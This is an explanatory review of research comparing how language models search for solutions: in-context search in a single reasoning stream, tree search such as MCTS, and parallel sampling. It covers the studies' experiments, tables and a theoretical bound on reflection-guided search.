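Phrases such as "let me try another approach" are common in the traces of reasoning models, but a model can write them without searching well. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) sets out three conditions for a systematic search. Every move must follow the rules of the problem, the search must reach a solution, and every state it visits must help find a solution or rule something out.

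They use a simple model to show why a search that misses branches can look better than it is. Suppose a solver explores a tree with two branches at every point. At each point it overlooks one of the branches with some probability and never comes back to it. If *q* is the probability of overlooking nothing at a given point, *d* is the depth of the tree and *m* is the number of solutions at the bottom, its chance of finding at least one solution is

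1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*

With *q* = 0.9 and ten solutions, the solver succeeds 99% of the time at depth 10, 77% at depth 20, 38% at depth 30 and 6% at depth 50. Anyone who tested it only on shallow problems would think it was almost perfect. The formula treats the solutions as independent, though in a real tree many of them share branches. It also assumes that the solver never finds a branch it has overlooked, though it might if it started again.

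Lu and colleagues looked for such failures by giving models eight tasks with known procedures, such as factorising a number or listing all the distinct orderings of a set of items. They made the models write their reasoning in a fixed format so a program could check every step. The errors included skipping part of the search, backing up to the wrong state, returning to states already explored, and giving a final answer that didn't match the trace. In one attempt to make 24 from four numbers, a model alternated between the same two ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

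On the ordering task, all six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew. The share fell faster for the smaller models.

Listing every possibility tests completeness strictly, but most problems need only one solution, and a good solver finds it without visiting most of the tree. Long lists also use up the token budget, so part of the decline may have little to do with search. The newest of the six models dates from April 2025, and later ones may do better.

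*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, the 2026 study that linked larger written trees to more wins, let models reason in their own words. The models played four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. The researchers chose this game because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess.

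Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games. Thirteen of them, including those from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Claude and Gemini, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 traces from the other 14. GPT-5 converted the trace from each turn into a search tree by listing the moves the playing model considered, the replies it expected to each one, its answers to those replies, and so on. A person did the same by hand for 140 traces. The person's tree and GPT-5's were identical in 75% of cases, and most of the rest differed by about one move.

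The models' search trees were shallow. Depth is how many moves ahead a model looks, counting both players' moves. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 across models, with a mean of 1.8. Earlier research on people playing the same game estimated their depth at between 4 and 6, and higher for stronger players. The comparison is rough because the earlier researchers had to infer depth from the moves people chose, while the models' depth comes from what they wrote.

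Models that searched more broadly, by considering more first moves, won more games. Search depth made no detectable difference after controlling for breadth.

### Does the written search decide the answer?

A model may write out a line of play and then choose its move for some other reason. The four-in-a-row researchers tested for this by comparing how well two rules predict a model's choice from its own search tree. One rule uses the whole tree, scoring the positions at the ends of the branches and working backwards on the assumption that each player will choose what is best for them. The other rule is *myopic* and scores only the position immediately after each first move.

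Suppose a model is choosing between two moves. Move A leads to a position with a score of 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to 1. Move B leads to a position with a score of 3, and the best reply reduces it to 2. A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, while a myopic player, who uses only the scores before the reply, chooses A.

The myopic rule predicted choices better than the whole-tree rule for every model analysed. On turns where only one rule predicted the choice correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the whole-tree rule 512 times. Earlier research had found the opposite for people playing this game.

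The researchers also fitted a rule that mixes the two, with a weight between 0 and 1 on the deeper positions. In the example above, the choice switches from A to B once the weight exceeds two-thirds. The fitted weight was close to zero for every model. With a more general way of scoring positions, three models had weights between 0.21 and 0.44, so deeper positions may have some influence on those models' choices.

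These are correlations, so the researchers also deleted certain paragraphs from the traces of three models. They then gave each model its shortened trace and had it choose a move again without further thinking. The table shows how often the move changed.

| What the model saw | Moves that changed (three models) |
|---|---|
| Trace without the final decision | 0–2.1% |
| Also without the analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
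| Also without the longest analysis of a rejected move, instead of the chosen one | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Without the chosen move's analysis, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The written text influences the choice, since deleting the analysis of the chosen move changes the outcome in a third or more of cases. But restoring the paragraphs about first moves recovers almost all of the effect, and the deeper analysis adds very little. The models still chose the same move in 40–68% of cases without its analysis, so much of the decision must come from the rest of the trace or from computation that the models never write down.

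This test can miss lookahead that affected the model's choice. A paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict, such as that the move looks strong, which the model reached by looking further ahead. Deleting the calculation but keeping the verdict would then leave the choice unchanged, even if the calculation had produced the verdict. The fitted rules avoid this problem because they use the positions, not the wording. They do depend on a reasonable way to score a position, but the result mostly held up with a second scoring method.

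The researchers suggest three explanations. Transformers may be bad at passing values back up a tree when the relevant text is spread over a long context. The models may have learned to respond to immediate threats, and those that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. Ignoring deep analysis may also be sensible if a model's predictions become less reliable the further ahead it looks.

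The finding may not apply to puzzles and mathematics. In four-in-a-row the model has to give only a first move, so it can write a deep analysis and ignore it. In Countdown the answer is the whole path, so a model trained on search traces can't solve the 308 puzzle without writing out steps that end at 308, and once it has written them, the written search has found the answer. Something similar holds for a proof or a long calculation, as long as the final answer uses the steps the model worked out.

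A stronger test for games would change the content of the deep analysis instead of deleting it. Researchers could take a trace in which a move looks good and holds up, insert an opponent's reply that refutes it, and remove any later verdict on the move. The model should then switch to another move if the written search decides its answer, but still play the refuted move if the model is myopic. The most informative positions would be those where the immediate impression and the deeper analysis favor different moves.

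The other option is to look inside the network, as Saparov and colleagues did with their graph models. Their method requires many runs of the model, and the number grows with the square of the input length, so it isn't practical for a trace of thousands of tokens. Editing traces takes much less compute, but outside researchers can do it only with models whose full chain of thought is visible.

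## Which kind of search solves more problems at equal compute?

Which kind of search solves more problems depends on the task, the compute budget and the model's training. Most direct comparisons use small models on puzzles. Several match the number of attempts or search steps but not tokens, so their budgets are only roughly equal.

A 2025 Stanford student project made the most direct comparison between in-context search and MCTS. It tested both with 3-billion-parameter models on 3,000 problems from a generalised Game of 24, a relative of Countdown in which the usual target is 24. In-context search solved more problems at small and medium budgets. Beyond about 20,000 tokens, its accuracy fell sharply, while that of MCTS kept rising and reached 51.13%.

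An experiment at a single budget could therefore have favoured either method. But the fall may not reveal much about in-context search in general. A larger budget shouldn't hurt a model that can stop once it has an answer, so a sharp drop suggests that this model handled very long text poorly, and the project did have a context limit. The project also made only one refinement pass, used shallow trees and was not peer reviewed. On deeper problems, where an early mistake wastes more work, the curves might cross at a different budget or not at all.

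### One long stream against many short attempts

Other studies compare a single stream with parallel sampling instead of tree search. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. For each type of puzzle, one model learned from the written-out traces of a depth-first search and answered in a single stream of up to 4,096 tokens. Another learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts, which a program then checked. The researchers compared the two at the same number of operations, including the extra attention operations that a longer stream requires.

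As in *Stream of Search*, the Countdown puzzles had four numbers, and the search program solved 57% of them. The Sudoku grids were hard, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. On these, the search program also used seven rules that human solvers use, and it solved 98% of the grids.

The researchers tested the models on 200 new puzzles. Independent attempts did better on Countdown across the range of budgets, and the single stream did better on Sudoku. In both games, independent attempts gained about the same amount from each doubling of compute, while the single stream gained less each time. So its lead on Sudoku shrank as the budget grew.

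According to Qin and colleagues, the depth of the search tree is a key reason for the difference. In Countdown, an independent attempt that goes wrong at the start wastes only two more steps. A Sudoku with 60 empty cells is more like the earlier 30-step problem, where starting again after each mistake was very wasteful. However, the Sudoku traces were also far more successful than the Countdown traces, and a model that imitates a search is unlikely to do much better than the search itself. Two games are too few to separate the effect of depth from that of better training data.

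The researchers found two reasons why the single stream lost on Countdown. The first was that the model had copied an inefficient search. They counted the wrong endings each method reached before finding a solution. The single stream's count tended to be high on the same puzzles where the depth-first search had made many mistakes, while the model trained on solutions usually needed fewer than ten attempts. These counts leave out puzzles that a model never solved, so they cover slightly different sets of puzzles. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped the single stream, but not enough to overtake independent attempts.

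The second reason was that the traces spelled out too much. The researchers shortened them by leaving out the last step of each search path, so the model had to look one step ahead without writing it down. With this change, the single stream did about as well as independent attempts. Much of its original deficit therefore came from the format of the training data rather than from in-context search itself.

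Larger models didn't make up for poor traces. From 3 million to 144 million parameters, the single stream did not improve on Countdown, while the model trained on solutions did, so the gap between them widened. On Sudoku, both improved with size.

Qin and colleagues continued training both Countdown models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model answers the same question several times and training strengthens the answers that scored above the group's average. The single-stream model then solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles at its full 4,096 tokens, about as many as independent attempts had solved before reinforcement learning. This was well above the 57% success rate of the program it had learned from, even though the training puzzles were the same as before.

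The model trained on solutions also improved on its first attempt, solving just over 40% of puzzles. But further attempts helped it much less than before, because they had become too similar. For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 puzzles per attempt. One attempt at each puzzle would solve about 10 of them, but 64 attempts at each would solve nearly all. If training then makes the model certain to solve 40 puzzles and certain to fail on the other 60, it will solve 40 whether it gets one attempt at each puzzle or 64.

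This is probably the study's most relevant result for reasoning models, because developers also train those with reinforcement learning. That training can change how searching in one stream compares with sampling many answers. But the evidence comes from one puzzle and models of 17 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

### Does it help a reasoning model to see its earlier attempts?

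In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested full-size reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-14B and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 167 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

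In parallel sampling, the final answer to a mathematics problem was the most common one sampled, and the final answer to a coding problem was the program that passed the most tests. In sequential sampling, the model received either its last solution or all its previous ones, with a request such as "Please re-answer". These chains ran to eight solutions.

Every attempt in both methods had its own long chain of thought, so the study tests whether a model that has already searched for an answer does better on its next try when it can see its earlier solutions. It doesn't compare in-context search with parallel sampling.

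Parallel sampling usually beat sequential sampling on both tests, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash its advantage in coding was largest on the hard problems. In sequential sampling, showing the model only its last solution worked slightly better than showing it all its previous solutions. In mathematics, asking the model to find problems with its previous answer and improve it worked less well than asking it to answer again.

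Gu and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the gap. One is that parallel sampling chooses among several answers, while sequential sampling normally keeps the last one, even if an earlier one was right. To test this, they applied the same selection method to both. In mathematics, voting didn't improve the sequential answers. In coding, choosing the best program narrowed the gap, because some correct programs had become incorrect later in the chain. But a stronger set of tests widened the gap again, because parallel sampling had more good programs to choose from.

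Longer context doesn't seem to explain the gap. The gap remained when a model saw only its last solution, which usually takes up one or two thousand tokens, so its input wasn't much longer than in parallel sampling. The researchers also put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of them without the extra code and 63.2% with the largest amount, so length alone didn't hurt its performance.

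The evidence supports the remaining explanation, that the model explores less when it can see what it has already written. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its earlier solutions, it eventually used fewer than 2,000 tokens to think about a programming problem, although its thinking had no token limit. Its programs also became more alike. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.965, compared with 0.877 for programs written independently, where 1 means that the vectors representing two programs point in the same direction. On an AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 on its seventh attempt, then repeated this wrong answer with nearly the same argument.

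The researchers then gave the models error messages from the benchmark's hidden tests, so a model that wrote a wrong program always learned something about why it was wrong. Sequential sampling then caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for the 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, though not for the 7-billion-parameter one. Real users don't have the hidden tests, but the result shows that earlier failures are more useful when the model is reliably told what went wrong. A model that searches in one stream usually has to work that out for itself.

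One weakness of the study is that it matches the number of solutions, not tokens, and sequential attempts used less compute because they were shorter. If an independent attempt takes 12,000 tokens and each later attempt in a chain takes 2,000, eight independent attempts use 96,000 tokens, while a chain of eight uses 26,000. The chain could continue to 43 attempts for the same number of generated tokens. More attempts wouldn't necessarily help, though. On programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nothing from longer chains when it saw all its earlier solutions.

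### What parallel sampling can show about tree search

Unlike tree search, parallel sampling can't drop a bad start early or return to a good one. But tree search can do worse than parallel sampling when a poor value function sends it in the wrong direction, so a stream that loses to parallel sampling wouldn't necessarily lose to tree search.

Branches of a search tree usually don't have access to one another's text, and neither do independent attempts. Tree search should therefore avoid the repetition that Gu and colleagues found, at least when it comes from copying earlier text. It also avoids the extra attention computation that a long stream requires. A single stream still did better than independent attempts on Sudoku, perhaps because it didn't have to redo its correct steps. But a tree program stores those steps too, so that result isn't evidence against tree search.

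### The same model with and without a tree program

A fairer test of tree search uses the same language model for both kinds of search. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) did this with Qwen3-0.6B on three kinds of puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks into a target arrangement (Blocks World), finding a way across a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles, and solving a version of Sokoban with two boxes.

In one version, a program ran best-first search and used the model as a value function, showing it only the current state, a possible move and the goal. In the other, the model wrote the whole search in one stream and could use everything it had already tried. Both versions first learned from a conventional search program, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions and short searches.

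The single stream recorded each move and the resulting state, but when it switched branches, it didn't record which earlier state it was continuing from. The researchers therefore trained another version that numbers every state and starts each step with the number of the state it extends, which they call a parent pointer. The table shows the share of puzzles solved after reinforcement learning, with the average number of search steps in brackets.

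| | Blocks World | Navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search | 99.8% (8.6) | 100% (17.0) | 99.1% (64.1) |
| Single stream | 97.3% (8.3) | 94.9% (14.8) | 85.9% (63.5) |
| Single stream with parent pointers | 100% (7.3) | 100% (14.3) | 89.6% (52.8) |

Without parent pointers, the single stream used slightly fewer steps than best-first search but solved fewer puzzles, so access to the whole history was not enough to give it a clear advantage. With parent pointers, it matched or beat best-first search on two of the three puzzles and used 15–18% fewer steps on all three.

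The model still solved fewer Sokoban puzzles than the search program, but that comparison was uneven because the program computed the result of each move exactly, while the model had to work it out itself and sometimes made illegal moves. When the researchers blocked illegal moves, the model with parent pointers solved 98.9% of the puzzles in an average of 54.7 steps. Its success rate was almost the same as that of best-first search. It also took about nine fewer steps, but that difference is less certain because its standard error is about five.

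Without parent pointers, the single stream made most of its Sokoban errors by miscopying a solution it had already found. Its traces contained a path to the goal in about 96% of cases, judging by the researchers' breakdown of failures, but its final answer was correct in only 86%. With parent pointers, it found a path about as often but made this mistake less. A tree program avoids the mistake because it can follow the stored links back from the goal.

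Kang and colleagues counted search steps, which take different amounts of compute in the two methods. The single stream generates the text of each step. Best-first search needs no written reasoning, but it has the model score every possible next move, including the many it never makes. The study therefore doesn't show which method would solve more problems with equal tokens or operations. It also used only one small model, on puzzles where the current state contains all the information needed to choose a move. In a proof or a long program, failed attempts might contain more information that is useful elsewhere.

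*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler test, in which the model only chooses where to search next. A program supplies the possible next states and a noisy estimate of each visited state's value, and the model picks an unexplored state to visit. In one experiment, the trees had two branches at each point and a depth of six, which gives 126 states below the starting point. Qwen3-8B chose about as well as a program that picked at random, and it did worse with its thinking mode turned on. Given the same number of visits, some standard search methods did better than both the model and the random program.

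Training on search records improved Qwen3-8B's choices, and small transformers trained from scratch learned to imitate several search methods. As in the earlier graph experiments, the weakness seems to come at least partly from training and not only from the network's design. So a model that can write a long chain of thought may still use its search steps poorly.

Board games allow a similar comparison. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (December 2024), Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to predict the results of moves and judge positions in chess, Connect Four and other games. For external planning, the model guided an MCTS program. For internal planning, it learned to write a search tree as text and then choose a move. Both methods made it play better than it did without search, and with search it reached grandmaster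 level in chess. Planning inside the text can therefore help even in games, where the four-in-a-row study found that general reasoning models mostly ignored their deeper analysis. A likely reason for the difference is that Schultz and colleagues trained their model specifically to search.

### A tree that the model writes itself

Some methods combine features of in-context search and structured tree search. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B to list several possible next steps together and mark each as a goal, a dead end or worth extending. A program then copies the promising branches into separate contexts for the model to extend. The method uses no value function. The model can see the alternatives it has already listed at the same point, which helps it avoid repeating them, but it can't see unrelated branches.

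The researchers compared this with a model that learned to write the whole search in one stream, and with Tree of Thoughts running on a model trained only on correct solutions. In the grid puzzle, the models had to find a route, and they had trained on grids no larger than 10 × 10.

| Problems solved | Single stream | Tree of Thoughts | TSLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 47.0% | 32.0% | 100% |
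| Grids up to 10 × 10 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Grids up to 20 × 20 | 81.1% | 42.7% | 91.5% |
| GSM8K | 55.9% | 62.3% | 61.6% |

Tree of Thoughts counted as successful if any of its first 100 finished attempts was right, while the other methods had to give one answer. Even with this advantage, it did badly on the Game of 24 and on large grids. But it proposed only five steps at a time, with little randomness, and its model was not trained on any failed branches. The result shows that this version of tree search was weak, but it doesn't show that using an outside program is a bad way to search.

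The single stream is a better comparison because it was also trained on complete searches. TSLM's advantage over it was largest on the Game of 24. TSLM also correctly returned no solution for 97 of 100 impossible puzzles. The single stream nearly always gave an invalid answer, and in the few other cases its trace ran on without finishing.

These scores don't come from equal budgets, since TSLM keeps exploring until it finds a goal or runs out of branches. On GSM8K, however, TSLM took less measured time than both alternatives. It can ignore irrelevant branches, which the single stream has to keep in its context. TSLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 67.2% when it could offer more than one candidate answer.

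TSLM got better results by hiding unrelated branches from the model, whereas in *LinTree* the model with access to all branches needed the fewest steps. The two studies used different models, tasks and traces, so these results don't directly contradict each other. Both studies improved on an ordinary stream by making the structure of the search explicit, which suggests that part of the gap between in-context search and tree search comes from models having trouble keeping track of the search. Better training formats might reduce that part of the gap.

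### When more tree search doesn't help

Tree search can also get worse as its budget grows. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran a standard form of MCTS with Llama2-7B and a trained value function. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 56.7% with 6,000–8,000 tokens per problem to 53.6% with 16,000–18,000. On the Game of 24, it fell from 84.3% with a medium budget to 82.9% with a large one. The GSM8K result is stronger evidence, because the drop on the Game of 24 is only a little larger than the typical variation between search settings, which was about one percentage point.

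At the large budget, standard MCTS did no better on GSM8K than using the same value function to choose the best of 32 independent attempts. The latter scored 53.4% with about 3,500 tokens, roughly a fifth as many as MCTS used. MCTS did much better on the Game of 24, but that comparison is less fair to independent attempts because the researchers chose among them with the fallible value function. A program could have checked the answers exactly.

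The standard method divided its effort poorly. In searches that had given wrong answers, the researchers found that the program had explored a few branches repeatedly and barely tried the others. The exploration term in MCTS is supposed to prevent this, but in practice it didn't. At the end, the program tends to choose the step it has visited most, so a large budget can reinforce an early mistake.

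Their remedy, ReSCALE, uses a procedure called Sequential Halving to choose each step in the answer. Suppose the program has eight candidate steps and can make 24 passes through the tree. It first makes one pass for each candidate and drops the worse half. It then makes two passes for each of the remaining four, drops the worse two, and makes four passes for each of the last two. Each round uses eight passes. Every candidate gets at least one pass, and none can use up the whole budget.

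ReSCALE also adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution when it selects the candidates. This lets it sample steps without repeating any, while still favouring those to which the model assigns a higher probability.

With these changes, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.1% at the smallest budget to 57.9% and then 58.4% at the largest. Accuracy on the Game of 24 reached 85.3%. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing Sequential Halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. The language model and the value function were the same as before, so tree search could scale with them even though standard MCTS did not.

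The improvement was still small for the amount of compute. On GSM8K, going from at most 2,000 tokens to at least 16,000 added 3.3 points. Llama2-7B also dates from 2023 and wasn't trained as a reasoning model, so these results can't show how ReSCALE would compare with a modern model searching in one stream.

*Beyond Fixed Budgets*, published in July 2026, found that two other tree searches had trouble at opposite ends of the budget range. It tested them on GSM8K and on Math500, a set of 500 harder problems, at budgets from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

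One method, DPTS, is based on MCTS and needs many passes before its value estimates become useful. With 3,000 tokens and the larger model, it failed to finish a solution on 74% of the Math500 problems. It did slightly better with the smaller model, finishing a solution on 29.4% of problems and answering 23.4% correctly, so most of its failures were problems it never finished. With 10,000 tokens, it finished at least one solution on 71.2% of problems and answered 45.5% correctly.

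The other method, SSDP, merges steps that score as similar in meaning and permanently discards the unexplored continuations of the step it removes. It made much better use of 3,000 tokens, finishing at least one solution on about two-thirds of the Math500 problems with either model. But even when allowed 10,000 tokens, it used only about 2,000 on average because it ran out of branches. The merging that saved so many tokens in the work of Wang and colleagues can therefore also stop a search too soon.

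SSDP did worst with the smaller model on GSM8K, where it solved 23.7% of problems and DPTS solved 28.4%. Of SSDP's 1,319 searches, 1,308 ended because nothing was left to explore. With the larger model, SSDP solved 56.6%. The same merging threshold can work very differently on another model. The researchers suggest that smaller models represent distinct ideas too similarly for SSDP to tell them apart.

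Research on earlier models had already found that the best method depends on the compute budget and the difficulty of the problem. In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared ways of using inference compute on competition mathematics with Google's PaLM 2. Beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, beat best-of-N at small budgets but lost its advantage at larger ones. On easy problems, it often made results worse by exploiting mistakes in the verifier. The researchers also trained a model to revise its answers. Easy problems benefited most from a series of revisions, and harder ones from a mixture of revisions and independent attempts.

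### The comparisons side by side

The reasons in the table are the most plausible ones from the experiments, and most of them have not had a separate test.

| Task | Winner | Budget range | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Game of 24 (Stanford project) | Single stream at first, then MCTS | Crossing at about 20,000 tokens | The stream's accuracy fell when it became very long |
| Countdown (Qin and colleagues) | Independent attempts, before reinforcement learning | Compute of one stream of up to 4,096 tokens | Short solutions, and inefficient, wordy training traces |
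| Sudoku (Qin and colleagues) | Single stream, by a shrinking margin | Compute of one stream of up to 4,096 tokens | Long solutions, and good training traces |
| AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench (Gu and colleagues) | Independent attempts over repeated answers | Up to eight solutions, tokens not matched | Models stayed close to their earlier solutions |
| Blocks World and navigation (Kang and colleagues) | Single stream, but only with parent pointers | Up to 200 steps for best-first search, tokens not matched | The model could keep track of what it had tried |
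| Sokoban (Kang and colleagues) | Best-first search, or nearly a tie with illegal moves blocked | Up to 200 steps for best-first search, tokens not matched | The program worked out each new state exactly |
| Game of 24 and large grids (*TSLM*) | A tree written by the model | Not matched | Different next steps, and no irrelevant branches in context |
| GSM8K (Ugadiarov and colleagues) | ReSCALE over standard MCTS | 6,000–18,000 tokens | Standard MCTS kept returning to a few branches |
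| Math500 (*Beyond Fixed Budgets*) | Merging over MCTS | Clearest at 3,000 tokens | MCTS often ran out of tokens before it finished a solution |

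## When is the difference in efficiency exponential?

The number of attempts a search needs is exponential if each extra step in the solution multiplies it by a constant. It is polynomial if it grows only as a fixed power of the number of steps *n*, such as *n* or *n*². Suppose a problem has 30 steps with five options at each, and only one sequence is correct. Random guessing takes 5³⁰ attempts on average, or about 9 × 10²⁰. With 60 steps, it takes about 9 × 10⁴¹. A method that needs attempts in proportion to the number of steps would need only twice as many for the longer problem.

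In July 2026, Wolf and colleagues published a theory of when in-context search achieves this kind of saving over independent attempts. The saving depends mostly on whether the model can identify where its failed attempts first went wrong.

### A model of in-context search

The theory starts with the probabilities that the language model gives to each possible next step before it has seen any failures. Multiplying them along a path gives the probability of a complete solution. Wolf and colleagues call this the *prior*, the statistical term for a belief held before seeing the evidence. Each independent attempt is a draw from the prior.

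In-context search runs in rounds. The model writes an attempt, either from the beginning or from a point it reached earlier. If the attempt is correct, the search ends. If not, the model reflects on it and names one step as faulty. Both the attempt and this mark stay in the context, and they make the model less likely to take that step again:

score(*a*) = score₀(*a*) − *η* × *n*(*a*)

Here score₀(*a*) is the step's original score, *n*(*a*) is the number of marks against it, and *η* (eta) is the strength of each mark. The scores are logarithmic, so each mark multiplies the step's weight relative to the alternatives by *e*^(−*η*), which is about 0.37 when *η* is 1.

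In the 308 puzzle, the model assigned a probability of 0.6 to the opening 8 × 11 and 0.2 each to 8 − 1 and 4 × 8. With *η* = 1, one mark against 8 × 11 lowers its probability to 0.36, two lower it to 0.17, and three to 0.07. The lost probability is shared between the other two openings. A mark applies to a step only when it follows the same earlier steps, so these marks don't affect 8 × 11 elsewhere in the tree.

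A step counts as wrong in this theory if no correct solution begins with the steps up to and including it. So 8 × 11 = 88 is a wrong step even though the arithmetic is right.

### How plausible are the assumptions?

From any correct partial solution, the model must give the correct next steps a total probability of at least *γ* (gamma). This is a mild requirement, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/*γ*. Lowering *γ* from 0.2 to 0.001 makes the logarithm about four times as large, while independent sampling would need 200 times as many tries for that one step. But *γ* can't be zero, because searching can't solve a problem that needs an idea the model would never propose.

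The probability of a correct step, *γ*, may also fall as a problem gets longer. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured it on a task in which a model reconstructs a logical circuit and each step is harder than the last. It fell faster than linearly with depth for small models, but declined less for frontier models. Even if *γ* halved with every extra step, log(1/*γ*) would grow only linearly with *n*, so in theory in-context search would still scale polynomially.

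The theory also requires a limit, *W*, on the number of possible next steps at each point. In a four-number Countdown puzzle, *W* is 24. In ordinary language, *W* is hard to determine because a model can express the same bad idea in many ways. If marking one wording as bad had no effect on the others, *W* would be enormous and the guarantee would be of little use.

The most demanding assumption is about reflection. Once the same wrong step has ruined *m*ᵣ attempts, the model must identify it as the first wrong step with probability at least *p*ᵣ whenever it ruins another. Otherwise, the model may blame a later step of the ruined attempt, but never a correct one. Wolf and colleagues argue that finding the fault in a finished attempt is much easier than finding a solution among exponentially many candidates. That is plausible for errors such as a wrong sum, but less so for a valid step that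 cannot lead to a solution. For example, 8 × 11 = 88 is correct arithmetic, so to be sure that it is a dead end, the model has to rule out all 48 ways of finishing the puzzle or find a shortcut.

The model must then act on its own reflections by avoiding the steps it has marked. The experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that models often don't, since they stayed close to wrong answers that they could see. Wolf and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce the right behaviour:

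- A model that imitates the records of an efficient search closely enough has nearly the same success rate as that search. The number of training examples this takes is polynomial, growing roughly as *n*²*W*².
- Lowering the score by a fixed amount can be the best possible response to unreliable reflection. Suppose a mark falls on a wrong step with probability *p*ᵣ, now above one half, and otherwise on a correct one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the same update with *η* = log(*p*ᵣ / (1 − *p*ᵣ)). If reflection is right three times in four, each mark divides the step's odds by three.

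A model rewarded for correct answers would therefore do best by learning something like this rule. But the argument doesn't show that reinforcement learning would teach it the rule, and Wolf and colleagues say they haven't modelled the full training process.

Finally, the model must never resume from a partial solution it has already rejected, but real models often do. Wolf and colleagues measured how many failed attempts at AIME 2025 looped back to a rejected partial solution in this way, for three Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

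| Model size | Always taking the likeliest token | Sampling among likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

Loops became less common as the models got larger but still appeared in more than a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's failures. The theory therefore describes ideal behavior that these models only partly achieve.

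### How many attempts does it take?

Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that in-context search finds a correct solution, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, within a number of rounds that grows as

*T* ~ *n* × *W* × *m*ᵣ + (*n* × *W* / (*p*ᵣ × *η*)) × log(1/*γ*) + (1/*p*ᵣ²) × log(1/*δ*)

*T* is the number of rounds, *n* is the largest number of steps in a solution, and *δ* is the accepted risk of failure. As before, *W* is the number of options at each point, *m*ᵣ is the number of failures before reflection becomes reliable, *p*ᵣ is the chance that it then identifies the first wrong step, *η* is the strength of a mark, and *γ* is the smallest chance of a correct next step. The formula is for a problem with one correct solution.

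The proof counts wrong turns. A correct path with *n* steps and *W* options at each step has at most *n* × *W* wrong turns, and every failed attempt leaves the path at one of them. Ruling out a wrong turn also rules out every sequence that continues from it, so the search never has to check the 5³⁰ complete sequences one by one.

The formula's first term counts the rounds in which reflection isn't yet reliable, up to *m*ᵣ for each wrong turn. The middle term counts the rounds needed to mark every wrong turn often enough. A wrong turn needs more marks if the correct step starts out unlikely, and fewer if each mark is strong. Dividing by *p*ᵣ allows for reflections that name some other step, and the last term allows for bad luck.

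Suppose that in the 30-step problem with five options per step, reflection becomes reliable after two failures and then identifies the first wrong step 30% of the time. With *η* = 1, *γ* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.05, the three terms are 300, about 805 and about 33. The total is about 1,140 rounds, compared with 9 × 10²⁰ attempts for random guessing.

However, the formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors, which Wolf and colleagues give in their proof. With these included, the same values give a guarantee of about 21,000 rounds. The proof requires about 20 correct marks on each wrong turn, so that the model probably won't take it again, while the formula includes only log(1/0.2), or 1.6. The 21,000 rounds are an upper limit, and a real search that met the assumptions might be much faster.

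Even when the difference in growth is exponential, the gap on a particular problem can be small. In the earlier example where a model got each of 30 steps right with probability 0.7, independent sampling took about 44,000 attempts on average. If *γ* is 0.7 and the other values stay the same, the full guarantee for in-context search is about 19,600 rounds, which is not much better. With 60 steps, independent sampling takes about 2 billion attempts, while the guarantee rises only to about 42,000 rounds.

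### When reflection names the wrong step

The saving disappears if reflection identifies only late steps as wrong. Wolf and colleagues consider a model that marks steps as wrong only in the second half of its attempts until it has eliminated all the wrong steps there. If every wrong start has at least two continuations at each point, the chance of a correct first step stays the same for 2^(*n*/2) rounds, where *n* is the number of steps in an attempt. For 30 steps, that is 32,768 rounds.

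This happens because a mark lowers the score of one step and leaves the steps before it unchanged. At least 2^(*n*/2) late steps follow each wrong first step, and each round can eliminate only one of them. Efficiency depends on which step the model marks, not on when it detects the failure. A model that detects a failure only at the end can still search efficiently if it then traces the failure back to the first step.

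After many failures that all began with 8 × 11, a real model might also escape this trap by becoming less likely to start that way, even though every mark was against a later step. The theory's update rule doesn't allow this, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a smarter rule could make up for late reflection.

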